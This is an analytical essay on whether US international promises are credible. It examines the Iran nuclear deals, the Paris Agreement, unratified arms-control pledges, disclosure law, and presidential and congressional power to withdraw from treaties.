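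In February 2022, while Joe Biden was trying to revive the agreement, Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told the *Financial Times* that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee. He suggested that Congress should at least issue a political statement of support. Foreign governments rarely ask specifically for the Senate's involvement, so this is notable evidence that a partner can value a legislature's backing. Congress issued no such statement, and the talks failed.

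### What Iran asked for in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then mediated talks on a longer settlement. There is no public sign that Iran asked for a vote in Congress this time. Its chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said Iran would sign only after securing concrete concessions, including billions of dollars from frozen accounts, according to DPA's *Iran demands concrete concessions before signing agreement with US* (2026). The Jerusalem Post quoted him as writing that Tehran did not trust guarantees or words and would not act unless the other side acted first.

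He got part of this. Under the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the United States had to start lifting its naval blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil exports as soon as both sides signed. It also promised to make frozen Iranian funds available, through procedures the two sides would agree on later. Talks on the harder questions, including enrichment and the end of sanctions, would start only once the United States had begun these steps and Iran had begun reopening the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. The final deal would then go to the United Nations Security Council for a binding resolution. The memorandum does not mention Congress.

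A party that doubts a promise can sensibly demand some of the benefits in advance, but doing so makes its own promise less credible. Suppose Iran values its enriched uranium at 30, and sanctions relief would be worth 50 to it if the relief lasted and nothing if it did not. If Iran thinks the chances are even, the relief is worth 25 on average, and Iran will refuse to give up the uranium. If the United States instead provides 20 of the 50 at the start, the deal is worth 35 on average (20 plus half of the remaining 30), so Iran will sign. But once Iran has the 20, it can expect only another 15 for giving up uranium it values at 30, so the United States has reason to doubt that it will.

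The promised Security Council resolution was a different kind of guarantee, because the United States could not repeal it alone. Russia or China could veto the repeal. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* supports putting any new nuclear agreement before the Council to reinforce it. But the United States could also veto any attempt to enforce the resolution against itself. The Council had endorsed the 2015 deal too, and Trump still left it.

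### Signature, review and collapse

Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the memorandum on 17 June. Iran had its own form of ratification, in Putnam's broad sense, because the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, could have vetoed the deal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), he announced that he had given his permission despite having a "different view" of what the text should include.

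On the day of the signing, the senior Democrats on three House committees, Meeks, Smith and Himes (2026), were still asking the secretary of state for the full text and any side agreements. The White House sent the text the next day, according to Dawn's *The ‘Islamabad MoU’ raising hopes for peace in Mideast* (2026). Senators from both parties wanted to review any deal from the talks. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, said the law required a review and a vote on any nuclear deal, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Senators demand congressional review in Iran nuclear negotiations* (2026). Dawn also reported that Trump, apparently joking, told reporters he would like to send the deal to Congress and advise it not to approve, because Congress would then approve it.

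The State Department later reported the memorandum to Congress as a non-binding instrument resting on the president's authority alone. The 2015 review act could still apply, since it covers non-binding deals. Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) argues that it does, and that the administration ignored its rules on reporting, certification and delayed sanctions relief. If so, the president promised Iran something he had no power to deliver on time, because the memorandum required immediate oil waivers and the act would have forbidden relief from statutory sanctions during the review.

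The longer-term promises had a similar weakness. FDD Action's *Urgent Questions for Congress on the Iran MOU* (2026), from an advocacy group that wanted tougher terms, noted that several central provisions concerned sanctions and other powers that belong to Congress. A president can waive many statutory sanctions, but only Congress can repeal them. By leaving Congress out, the negotiators reached an agreement quickly but postponed the risk of involuntary defection until the final deal.

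The memorandum failed before any of this mattered. About two weeks after the announcement, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha, but fighting resumed in earnest on 8 July. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reported that the 60 days allowed for a final deal ran out in August without one. On 25 August a Pakistani minister spoke of "restoration" of the memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan-Iran talks make progress on restoring Islamabad MoU* (2026).

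By November the two governments were exchanging new proposals through mediators. Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) describes an offer that Iran would discuss only after Washington had met seven demands. In December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the memorandum was no longer on the agenda, though he described Iran's latest plan as largely based on the memorandum's framework. Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (2026) reports that his basic condition was a credible guarantee against another war. State-run Press TV's *War, sanctions, talks* (2026) reports that in the same interview he accused the United States of violating both the 2015 deal and the memorandum. He again wanted the United States to act first, after which Iran would reopen the strait.

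The evidence doesn't suggest that the missing vote caused this collapse. The president who signed the memorandum was still in office, no legislature had refused to carry it out, and each side accused the other of attacking. A Senate vote can do little to save a ceasefire that breaks down within two weeks. The 2015 deal is better evidence of what a partner loses without a legislative vote, because it was working when a new president ended it.

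### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change is binding under international law, but the emissions target that each country sets for itself is not. American negotiators needed the targets to be non-binding because a binding target would have strengthened the case that the agreement had to go to the Senate. On the last day of the conference in December 2015, they found that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, and they insisted on "should." The other countries therefore accepted a weaker promise so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

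Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 on his own authority. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw and would stop carrying out the agreement at once. The exit clause delayed the withdrawal because no country could give notice until three years after the agreement came into force, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States formally left on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country became a member again 107 days after it had left. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The three-year wait had already passed, so only the notice period applied, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

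Congress did not vote on any of these four moves. The exit clause kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term but did not require it to do anything to meet its target.

### Unratified promises that lasted

Governments have kept some promises that no legislature approved. SALT II, Carter's unratified treaty with the Soviet Union, capped each side's long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Although Ronald Reagan's administration considered it dead, he announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over a limit. The United States first exceeded a SALT II cap in November 1986, when it fitted cruise missiles to another B-52 bomber. By then the treaty would have expired even if it had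 entered into force.

Soviet behaviour was more mixed. The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to cut its missile launchers and bombers from about 2,500 to 2,250, which it never did, and Reagan accused it of testing a forbidden type of missile. But both sides mostly observed the limits on expanding their arsenals. Each could watch the other's launchers by satellite and respond to a build-up with one of its own. The Americans also had a reason to preserve the caps, because the Soviet Union was well placed to add warheads to its large missiles without them.

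The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to nuclear reductions in 1991 without even a joint text. On 27 September, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both leaders wanted to bring thousands of small, portable warheads under central control quickly. A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after the announcements.

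The trade-off for this speed was that the pledges included no inspections, so nobody could check the results. American officials later complained that Russia had not entirely carried out its side. Nothing holds the United States to its own pledge either. Congress has since funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of what Bush promised without breaking any treaty.

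In both cases the promise mostly continued to suit the people who had to keep it. Reagan had criticised SALT II as a candidate but still found its limits useful in office. The two American parties disagreed about whether the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement were good for the country, so a change of president was enough to end American participation. A legislature's consent would add the most credibility to divisive promises like these, but they are also the least likely to get it.

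### Telling Congress afterwards

Congress cannot vote on every arrangement, but it can require the executive to disclose what it has promised. In 1969 a congressional subcommittee began investigating American commitments abroad and discovered military aid and base agreements that Congress had not known about. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 then required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force.

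The act did not cover non-binding deals until Congress amended it in 2022. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report each month on both binding agreements and "qualifying" non-binding instruments, once after the parties conclude them and again after they take effect. It must also explain the legal authority for each and publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. A non-binding instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior opposition member of a foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the department provided the text in its May report.

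Congress told its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check how well the new system works. GAO's *International Commitments* (June 2026) covers the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late, nearly a third. These appeared an average of 2.3 monthly reports late, and Congress learned of one agreement about five months after it was concluded. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time, and it spread the material over four web pages with no way to search across them by country or subject.

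These figures cover only what the department reported, so they don't show how many deals agencies failed to pass on. An agency does not need the department's permission to conclude a non-binding instrument, and the agency is the first to judge whether the instrument is significant enough to report.

The amendment also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Legal scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service suspect that this excludes many instruments. Military promises are often the ones another state most needs to rely on, and they were also what alarmed Congress in 1969.

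Non-binding oral promises seem to be another gap. The act requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements but has no explicit rule for non-binding ones, and the department's regulations do not seem to mention them. A court might read the omission as deliberate. Such promises can be very important. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, but he refused to put the promise in writing. The missiles were gone by the following April. Secrecy probably made the promise possible, since the administration did not want to be seen trading away an ally's weapons. But it also left the Soviet Union unable to prove the promise existed if President Kennedy had broken it.

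### Can disclosure replace consent?

Publishing the text of a deal adds some of the credibility that a legislative vote would. Legislators can object to a published text, and their objections show the partner how much opposition the deal faces, as the 47 senators' objections showed Iran. Publication also makes it harder for an administration to promise incompatible things to different countries. Legislators who dislike a deal can pass a law against it or refuse to fund it, so if they have read the text and done neither, the partner can be somewhat more confident in the deal.

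But Congress's silence is weak evidence of support. A senator who votes for a treaty has to defend that vote later, whereas one who receives a monthly list of agreements has promised nothing and may not have read it. Disclosure also doesn't give Congress the power to reject an agreement, so the president doesn't have to win over sceptics or make the extra effort that ratifying a treaty requires. The department's legal explanations add little, since it gave the same one for the Islamabad Memorandum as for an understanding on military uses of AI.

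Timing is the larger problem. The act's ordinary schedule gave the State Department until the end of July 2026 to report a memorandum signed on 17 June, and the fighting had resumed three weeks before that deadline. The White House sent the text much sooner because legislators were demanding it. The 2015 review act comes closer to requiring consent because it delays the deal's benefits while Congress reviews it, but it works only if the administration accepts that the act applies.

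Outsiders may be able to enforce part of the disclosure law. The publisher of *Lawfare*, an online magazine on national security law, sued the State Department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August 2026 a federal court allowed most of the case to proceed, reasoning that being denied information the law makes public is a real injury. The ruling is useful to Congress because courts have often refused to hear challenges to the president's conduct of foreign policy. It could help the public get texts on time, but it would not require a legislative vote on their contents.

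## Who can withdraw from a ratified treaty

Senate approval does not necessarily make a treaty hard for an American president to leave, even when the vote is lopsided. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 to 5 and the United Nations climate convention without opposition. Presidents have since given notice to leave all three, and none of them asked the Senate first.

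The Constitution does not say who may end a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice filled that gap. In 1798 Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. For most of the nineteenth century, Congress and the president shared the decision, and Congress often authorised or instructed the president to give notice of termination. In 1846, after Congress acted on an agreement with Britain over the Oregon Territory, the secretary of state told his envoy in London that "Congress have spoken their will" and that the president had a duty to conform.

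William McKinley's administration was the first to withdraw from treaty commitments without Congress, when it ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Ten years later, a State Department lawyer still thought that acting jointly with Congress was the more "effective and unquestionable" method. But withdrawals without Congress became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were normal by the end of the twentieth century. Congress seldom objected, and later presidents could cite its silence as acceptance.

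### Goldwater v. Carter

In 1978, expecting Jimmy Carter to break with Taiwan, Congress passed a law stating that the president should consult it before any change affecting the defence treaty. Carter announced the treaty's end that December without Congress's consent, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them because he thought the president and Congress shared the power to end treaties. An appeals court reversed the ruling, holding that Carter could end this particular treaty alone.

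The U.S. Supreme Court disposed of *Goldwater v. Carter* on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end. Six justices voted to have the complaint dismissed, but no five of them agreed on a reason.

| Justices | Position |
|---|---|
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart and Stevens | Dismiss, because the question is political and belongs to the president and Congress |
| Powell | Dismiss, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed the president |
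| Marshall | Dismiss, without giving a reason |
| Blackmun and White | Hear full argument before deciding |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter, because ending the treaty followed from his power to recognise the government in Beijing |

Justice William Rehnquist of the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that judges had no standard to apply, since the Constitution does not say who can withdraw from a treaty and different treaties might call for different procedures. Justice Lewis Powell thought this reasoning would also keep the courts out of a dispute in which a president announced that a defence treaty would take effect after the Senate had rejected it, even though the Constitution plainly requires the Senate's consent. In his view, if Congress had formally challenged President Carter, the Court would have had a duty to decide the case.

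Carter's withdrawal stood, and lower courts have relied on Rehnquist's opinion to dismiss later challenges, although the Supreme Court never held that presidents may leave treaties on their own. In practice, a president who leaves a treaty while Congress is silent takes very little legal risk.

### Three arms control treaties

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles so that neither could expect to strike first and then block the other's retaliation. George W. Bush wanted to build such defences and gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001. Thirty-one House members sued, but a district court dismissed the case as a political question, as Nevitt and Patel (2026) recount in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*. In response to the American withdrawal, Russia declared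 the day after it took effect that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Donald Trump's administration left it in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Barack Obama's administration had already accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty. A state may end a treaty in response to a serious breach, and requiring the United States to stay in a treaty Russia was breaking would not have made American promises more valuable. This exit is therefore weak evidence that Senate approval fails to restrain presidents.

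The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. In 2019 Congress required the executive to tell it at least 120 days before notifying the other members of an American withdrawal. The administration notified Congress and the other members on the same day, 22 May 2020. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, argued that leaving a treaty is a "quintessentially executive" choice that Congress cannot delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, this seems to be the first time the executive publicly claimed that its power to withdraw was exclusive. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action and nobody sued.

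Waiting the 120 days could have changed the result. The treaty required six months' notice, so the exit took effect on 22 November 2020, after Trump had lost the election but before he left office. If the administration had obeyed the statute, it could not have notified the other members before 19 September, and the exit could not have taken effect before 19 March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, so Biden could have kept the United States in the treaty without asking the Senate.

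*U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, a guest post by the law professor David Koplow (Krepon 2020), discusses a proposal by the Canadian scholar Peter Jones for keeping the United States in the treaty. The other members would simply ignore the American notice of withdrawal until Biden took office and could cancel it as unlawful. They did not try this. Biden's administration decided in 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December.

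### Notice periods and elections

Each of these treaties contained a clause that allowed a member to leave.

| Treaty | Notice the treaty requires | American notice | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | One year | December 1978 | 1 January 1980 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months, with reasons | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Six months, with reasons | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
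| Open Skies Treaty | Six months | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |
| UN climate convention | One year, after three years of membership | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| North Atlantic Treaty | One year | None | Not applicable |

The two missile treaties required a withdrawing state to describe the "extraordinary events" that had endangered its supreme interests, but they let that state judge for itself whether such events had occurred. The notice period is a firmer limit. It gives treaty partners time to prepare, and it does not depend on an American court to enforce it.

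A notice period can also give the next president a say. If presidents were equally likely to give notice at any point in a four-year term, a six-month period would run past the end of the term one time in eight, and a one-year period one time in four. A president can avoid this by giving notice early in the term. Only a four-year period would guarantee that a notice given in a president's final term would still be pending when a successor took office.

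A longer notice period makes a promise firmer but may discourage governments from joining. The law professor Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that exit clauses work like insurance, letting states accept more ambitious obligations than they would if they could never leave. Negotiators therefore must decide how much durability to give up for wider membership or stronger terms.

### Leaving the climate convention

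The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreed in 1992, is the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the convention and from dozens of other international bodies. His memorandum left some doubt about whether he meant a formal exit, because it defined withdrawal from United Nations bodies as ending participation or funding. The formal notice of withdrawal removed that doubt. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) dates the notice to 27 February 2026 and says the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027.

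The United States is therefore still a party, and it will be the first country to leave. Remaining a party has not made it comply. Susan Biniaz, a former climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith point out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the country failed to submit a mandatory emissions report in 2025.

A lawsuit against the exit from the climate treaty would probably fail. Biniaz and Galbraith describe the mainstream view that a president may leave a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent forbids it. A plaintiff would also need standing, a specific injury that a court could remedy. Even Harold Koh, who believes that withdrawal needs legislative approval, told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that it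 is hard for one person to claim an unusual harm because climate change harms everybody.

Lawyers disagree more about whether the United States could return without a new Senate vote, which would require 67 votes in a full Senate. Returning is easy under international law. The country would become a party to the UN climate convention 90 days after depositing the necessary document, and could rejoin the Paris Agreement 30 days later. A president who took office in January 2029 could complete both steps by late May.

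Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still in force. The resolution authorised the president to join and did not limit him to joining once. Unless the Senate or Congress cancels it, a later president can rejoin under it. Oona Hathaway agrees, and told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* that the United States had left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO and later returned to both without new approval from Congress. These precedents support the argument, but neither involved a two-thirds vote, because Congress had approved both memberships by joint resolution.

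Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia, notes that no court has tested Galbraith's theory. Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the Senate requirement leaves "no way back now." A court might refuse to decide this question too, and the president's choice would then stand.

Democratic politicians are already promising to reverse Trump's decision. At the UN climate summit in Turkey in November, they said the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici 2026, *US Democrats bring hope of climate comeback to COP31*). Some governments will welcome this, but Nevitt and Patel warn that other countries cannot rely on commitments that may disappear with each change of administration. Galbraith's theory would make it easier for the United States to return, but it would not make it harder to leave again.

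### The NATO statute

Congress has barred the president from unilaterally leaving one treaty, the North Atlantic Treaty. In December 2023 it passed a defence bill containing a clause by Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state. The Senate passed the whole bill by 87 votes to 13 and the House by 310 to 118 (Washington Times, 2023). Under the clause, the president may not suspend or end American membership of the treaty without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The clause also bans spending on an unauthorised exit and requires 180 days' notice to the foreign affairs committees.

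U.S. law bars the president from leaving NATO without either a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, which in practice needs 60 senators. If the courts enforced that law, 41 senators determined to prevent withdrawal could block both routes.

The statute resolves Powell's objection in *Goldwater*, because Congress has now formally opposed withdrawal by the president alone. It also weakens Rehnquist's objection, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that courts should decide whether a statute unconstitutionally intrudes on the president's foreign affairs powers. The larger obstacle to enforcement is finding someone with standing to sue. Individual legislators usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. Soldiers, or businesses that benefit from special trade rules for NATO members, might be able to show a personal injury, but this is uncertain.

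The House or the Senate would have a better claim if it authorised a lawsuit. The Senate's version of the clause authorised one in advance, but negotiators removed that provision, apparently at the House's request. Anderson (2024), in *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*, argues for restoring it because legislators who would authorise a lawsuit today might refuse once a president of their own party had acted. Authorising the suit in advance would make Congress's threat to sue more credible. Anderson first proposed the idea behind the statute, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst.

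If a court did hear the case, the executive would probably argue that the statute is unconstitutional. In its opinion on Open Skies, the Office of Legal Counsel claims that only the president may withdraw from treaties, because the nation must speak with one voice abroad. The executive could cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem, because only the president may recognise foreign governments. It could also point out that presidents may dismiss many officials whom the Senate confirmed, so the Senate does not always have a say in ending what it consented to.

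The statute's defenders can answer that the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and that a president cannot repeal ordinary laws alone. They can also cite the shared practice of the nineteenth century. Courts consider a president's power to be at its "lowest ebb" when it conflicts with a statute, so the executive would have to show that Congress has no authority here. Anderson thinks this would be much harder than the Office of Legal Counsel admits. The Congressional Research Service considers the outcome uncertain.

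In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). By October officials said there were no plans to leave. A bill introduced in September, the NATO Shield Act, would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and speed up court review. Raufoglu (2026), in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, describes the bill as bipartisan.

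Even a perfectly enforced ban on leaving NATO would protect only formal membership. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges each ally to help a member under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary," and the president commands the US armed forces. A president could stay in NATO but bring troops home and leave allies unsure whether help would come. A legislature's power to block withdrawal adds more credibility to a promise whose benefits follow from membership itself, such as a lower tariff, than to one that requires a new decision in a crisis.

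### Courts in South Africa and Britain

In 2017, courts in South Africa and the United Kingdom ruled that their governments could not withdraw from a treaty without parliament's approval. The US Supreme Court had avoided ruling on whether the president could withdraw alone.

In October 2016, South Africa's government notified the United Nations that it would leave the International Criminal Court. The constitution requires both houses of parliament to approve most treaties but has no explicit rule on withdrawal. The opposition Democratic Alliance sued, and in February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria declared the notice invalid, reasoning that if parliament must approve joining, it must also approve leaving. The court ordered the government to revoke the notice, and the government did so in March. The court's reasoning is essentially the mirror principle that Koh advocates for the United States.

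In the British case, *Miller*, the UK Supreme Court held by 8 votes to 3 in January 2017 that ministers needed an act of Parliament before giving notice to leave the European Union. Ministers can normally make and end treaties under powers inherited from the Crown, but EU membership was a source of British law and of rights that people could use in British courts, and only Parliament could remove those. The court did not adopt the mirror principle, and ministers would still be free to leave a treaty that was not a source of domestic law or rights.

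The rulings had different results. South Africa is still a member of the International Criminal Court. In Britain, Parliament passed a short act within two months, and the prime minister gave notice of withdrawal on 29 March 2017. Voters had chosen in a referendum to leave the European Union, and most legislators were unwilling to overrule them. A legislature's power to block withdrawal protects a treaty commitment only if legislators want to use it. In a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls a majority, that power may do little more than force a debate.

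### When each government reverses the last

American political parties now disagree about foreign policy more than they did for much of the Cold War. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that this makes it harder to win bipartisan support for treaties and raises the risk of large policy swings when the presidency changes hands. Rachel Myrick extended the argument to democracies in general in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025). Democracies have often seemed dependable because new governments kept most of their predecessors' foreign policy. Extreme partisanship weakens that advantage because their partners have to plan for both parties' policies.

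Suppose a party that opposes a treaty has an even chance of winning each presidential election and withdraws from it at once if it wins. If the president needs Congress's permission, assume Congress grants it 30 percent of the time. If both parties support the treaty, assume the president has a 5 percent chance of wanting to leave anyway after each election. These invented figures give the following percent chances that the United States will stay in the treaty through three elections.

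| | President can leave alone | President needs Congress's permission |
|---|---|---|
| One party supports the treaty | 12.5 | 61 |
| Both parties support it | 86 | 96 |

With these numbers, support from both parties adds more credibility to the promise than an exit veto does. The veto adds a lot to a divisive treaty but little to a popular one such as the North Atlantic Treaty, which is the one Congress chose to protect with a veto.

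Support from both parties at the time of the vote does not prevent a later withdrawal either. The Senate approved the climate convention unanimously under a Republican president, and another Republican president ordered the exit 34 years later. For a foreign government judging whether an American promise will last, both parties' current views are therefore a better guide than an old Senate vote. Recent votes, such as the one on the NATO statute, are more informative because many of the politicians who would have to defend the treaty took part in them.

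### What an entry veto can do on its own

The Senate's power to reject a treaty can filter out weakly supported promises, but it cannot stop a later president from leaving. If Depledge is right that rejoining needs a new vote, one president can take the United States out of a treaty and 34 senators can then keep it out, even if the next president and most of the country want to return. A treaty would then be more vulnerable to a single hostile president than an executive agreement, which a successor can restore within weeks. If Galbraith is right, the treaty is easier to restore, but it depends on each president's preferences much as an executive agreement does.

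Because a treaty needs the Senate's consent, the Senate could attach a condition that no president may withdraw without its approval. The mainstream view described by Biniaz and Galbraith is compatible with such a condition. But the Office of Legal Counsel's claim that the president has exclusive power to withdraw would also apply to it, so a treaty partner could not be sure that the condition would bind a later president until a court had ruled.

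## Putting an international promise into domestic statute

A president can make a binding international agreement without a two-thirds Senate vote if Congress approves it by ordinary statute, as it does for most trade deals. In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) argued that such agreements are more reliable than Article II treaties and that the United States should use them instead in almost every case.

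She means only agreements that both houses approve after reading the text. She does not regard an agreement that Congress authorises before it is negotiated as an adequate substitute for a treaty. Most of the executive agreements Nyarko studied were of other kinds than the one she defends, so his finding that treaties outlast executive agreements is weak evidence against her view.

### The case for a statute

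The political scientist Robert Dahl, whom Hathaway quotes, saw some merit in requiring a large majority now, such as two thirds of the Senate, for a promise that will bind later majorities, though he still preferred approval by both houses. Hathaway answers that a statute also needs the House, and that simple majorities in two chambers may reflect as much agreement as two thirds of one.

Her own figures suggest that the statutory route is often easier. By her count, the Senate had rejected 21 treaties, 12 of which had the support of most senators who voted. As statutes, those 12 would have had enough votes to pass the Senate, unless opponents had used its rules to prevent a vote, and would then have needed only a majority in the House.

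But her main argument is that after the vote, the government can start keeping its promise at once, because the statute that approves an agreement can also change any American laws that need changing. And a president cannot repeal a statute alone. She adds that foreign governments seem content with the method. They have readily made trade deals that Congress approved by statute, and most approve their own agreements the same way they pass ordinary laws.

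### Treaties that courts cannot enforce

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but American courts enforce only some of them directly. A self-executing treaty becomes domestic law as soon as it takes effect. A non-self-executing treaty binds the United States internationally, but courts cannot enforce its terms until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

This difference decided the case of José Medellín, a Mexican citizen whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder. The police never told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans.

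In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that this ruling bound the United States internationally. But it held, by 6 votes to 3, that the treaties behind the ruling were not self-executing. Under one of them, the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that the political branches would act, not as an instruction to judges. President George W. Bush had told state courts to comply, but the justices held that he could not make such a treaty domestic law by himself. Congress had passed no statute when Texas executed Medellín that August.

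The Senate had approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, and the president wanted to obey the ruling. The United States still broke its promise because no statute required Texas to comply. Hathaway thinks the decision raises doubts about whether many other American treaties are enforceable at home.

Treaties that require money have the same weakness, because only Congress can authorize the spending. In 1796, the House claimed the right to decide whether to fund a treaty with Britain that the Senate had already approved. The Senate usually tries to avoid this problem by waiting until Congress has passed the necessary law, or by making its consent conditional on it. But then the treaty needs two thirds of the Senate as well as majorities in both houses. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but when Hathaway wrote 16 years later, the United States had still not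 ratified it because Congress had not passed the law to carry it out.

Even a self-executing treaty can lose its force in American courts. If a treaty conflicts with a federal statute, judges apply whichever came later. In 1887 Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer living in San Francisco, sailed for China with a certificate that allowed him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates on 1 October 1888, despite US treaties with China, and officials turned him away a week later. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion in 1889 because the statute was newer than the treaties. The United States still owed China what it had promised, but American courts would not enforce that obligation.

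The same rule applies to agreements that Congress approved by statute, so Hathaway's method does not bind the next Congress. Congress can also provide the protection she wants by passing a law to carry out an Article II treaty, and that law binds the president just as firmly. The advantage of her method is that Congress can approve and implement an agreement in the same vote, so there is no period when the United States has made a promise it has no legal means of keeping.

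### Leaving the agreement and keeping the law

A president who regrets a promise might try to end the international obligation, the domestic law that carries it out, or both. Ending the obligation involves different powers from ending the law.

| Who acts | International obligation | Domestic law that carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | Can probably end it by giving notice, if the agreement allows exit and Congress has not forbidden it | Cannot repeal it, though it may lapse when the agreement ends |
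| Congress, by statute | Can tell the president to end it, but cannot speak to other states itself | Can repeal or override it |

In 1986 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and ordered the secretary of state to end two agreements with South Africa, which he did.

Some legal scholars, including John Yoo, have argued that a president needs Congress's permission to withdraw from an agreement that Congress approved by statute, because withdrawing would amount to repealing the statute. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, disagrees, arguing that Congress cannot conclude an international agreement, so its approval only adds to the president's own authority to make one. Withdrawing from the agreement therefore does not repeal the statute, just as withdrawing from a treaty does not repeal the Senate's resolution of consent. If presidents may withdraw from Article II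 treaties on their own, Bradley sees no good reason to treat these agreements differently.

Presidents have also acted alone to end international commitments. In 1955 Dwight Eisenhower ended a trade agreement with Ecuador, apparently without the consent of either Congress or Ecuador. Gerald Ford acted alone when he gave notice of leaving the International Labour Organization, as did Reagan when he gave notice of leaving UNESCO.

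Hathaway and Bradley are closer than they first appear. She accepts that a president can usually give notice unless Congress has forbidden it, and he accepts that a president cannot repeal the law that carries out the agreement. Both think that Congress can restrict exit when it approves an agreement, as it later did for NATO in a separate statute. (Hathaway adds that Congress should require a new statute for this. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not use resolutions that never go to the president to override executive decisions.)

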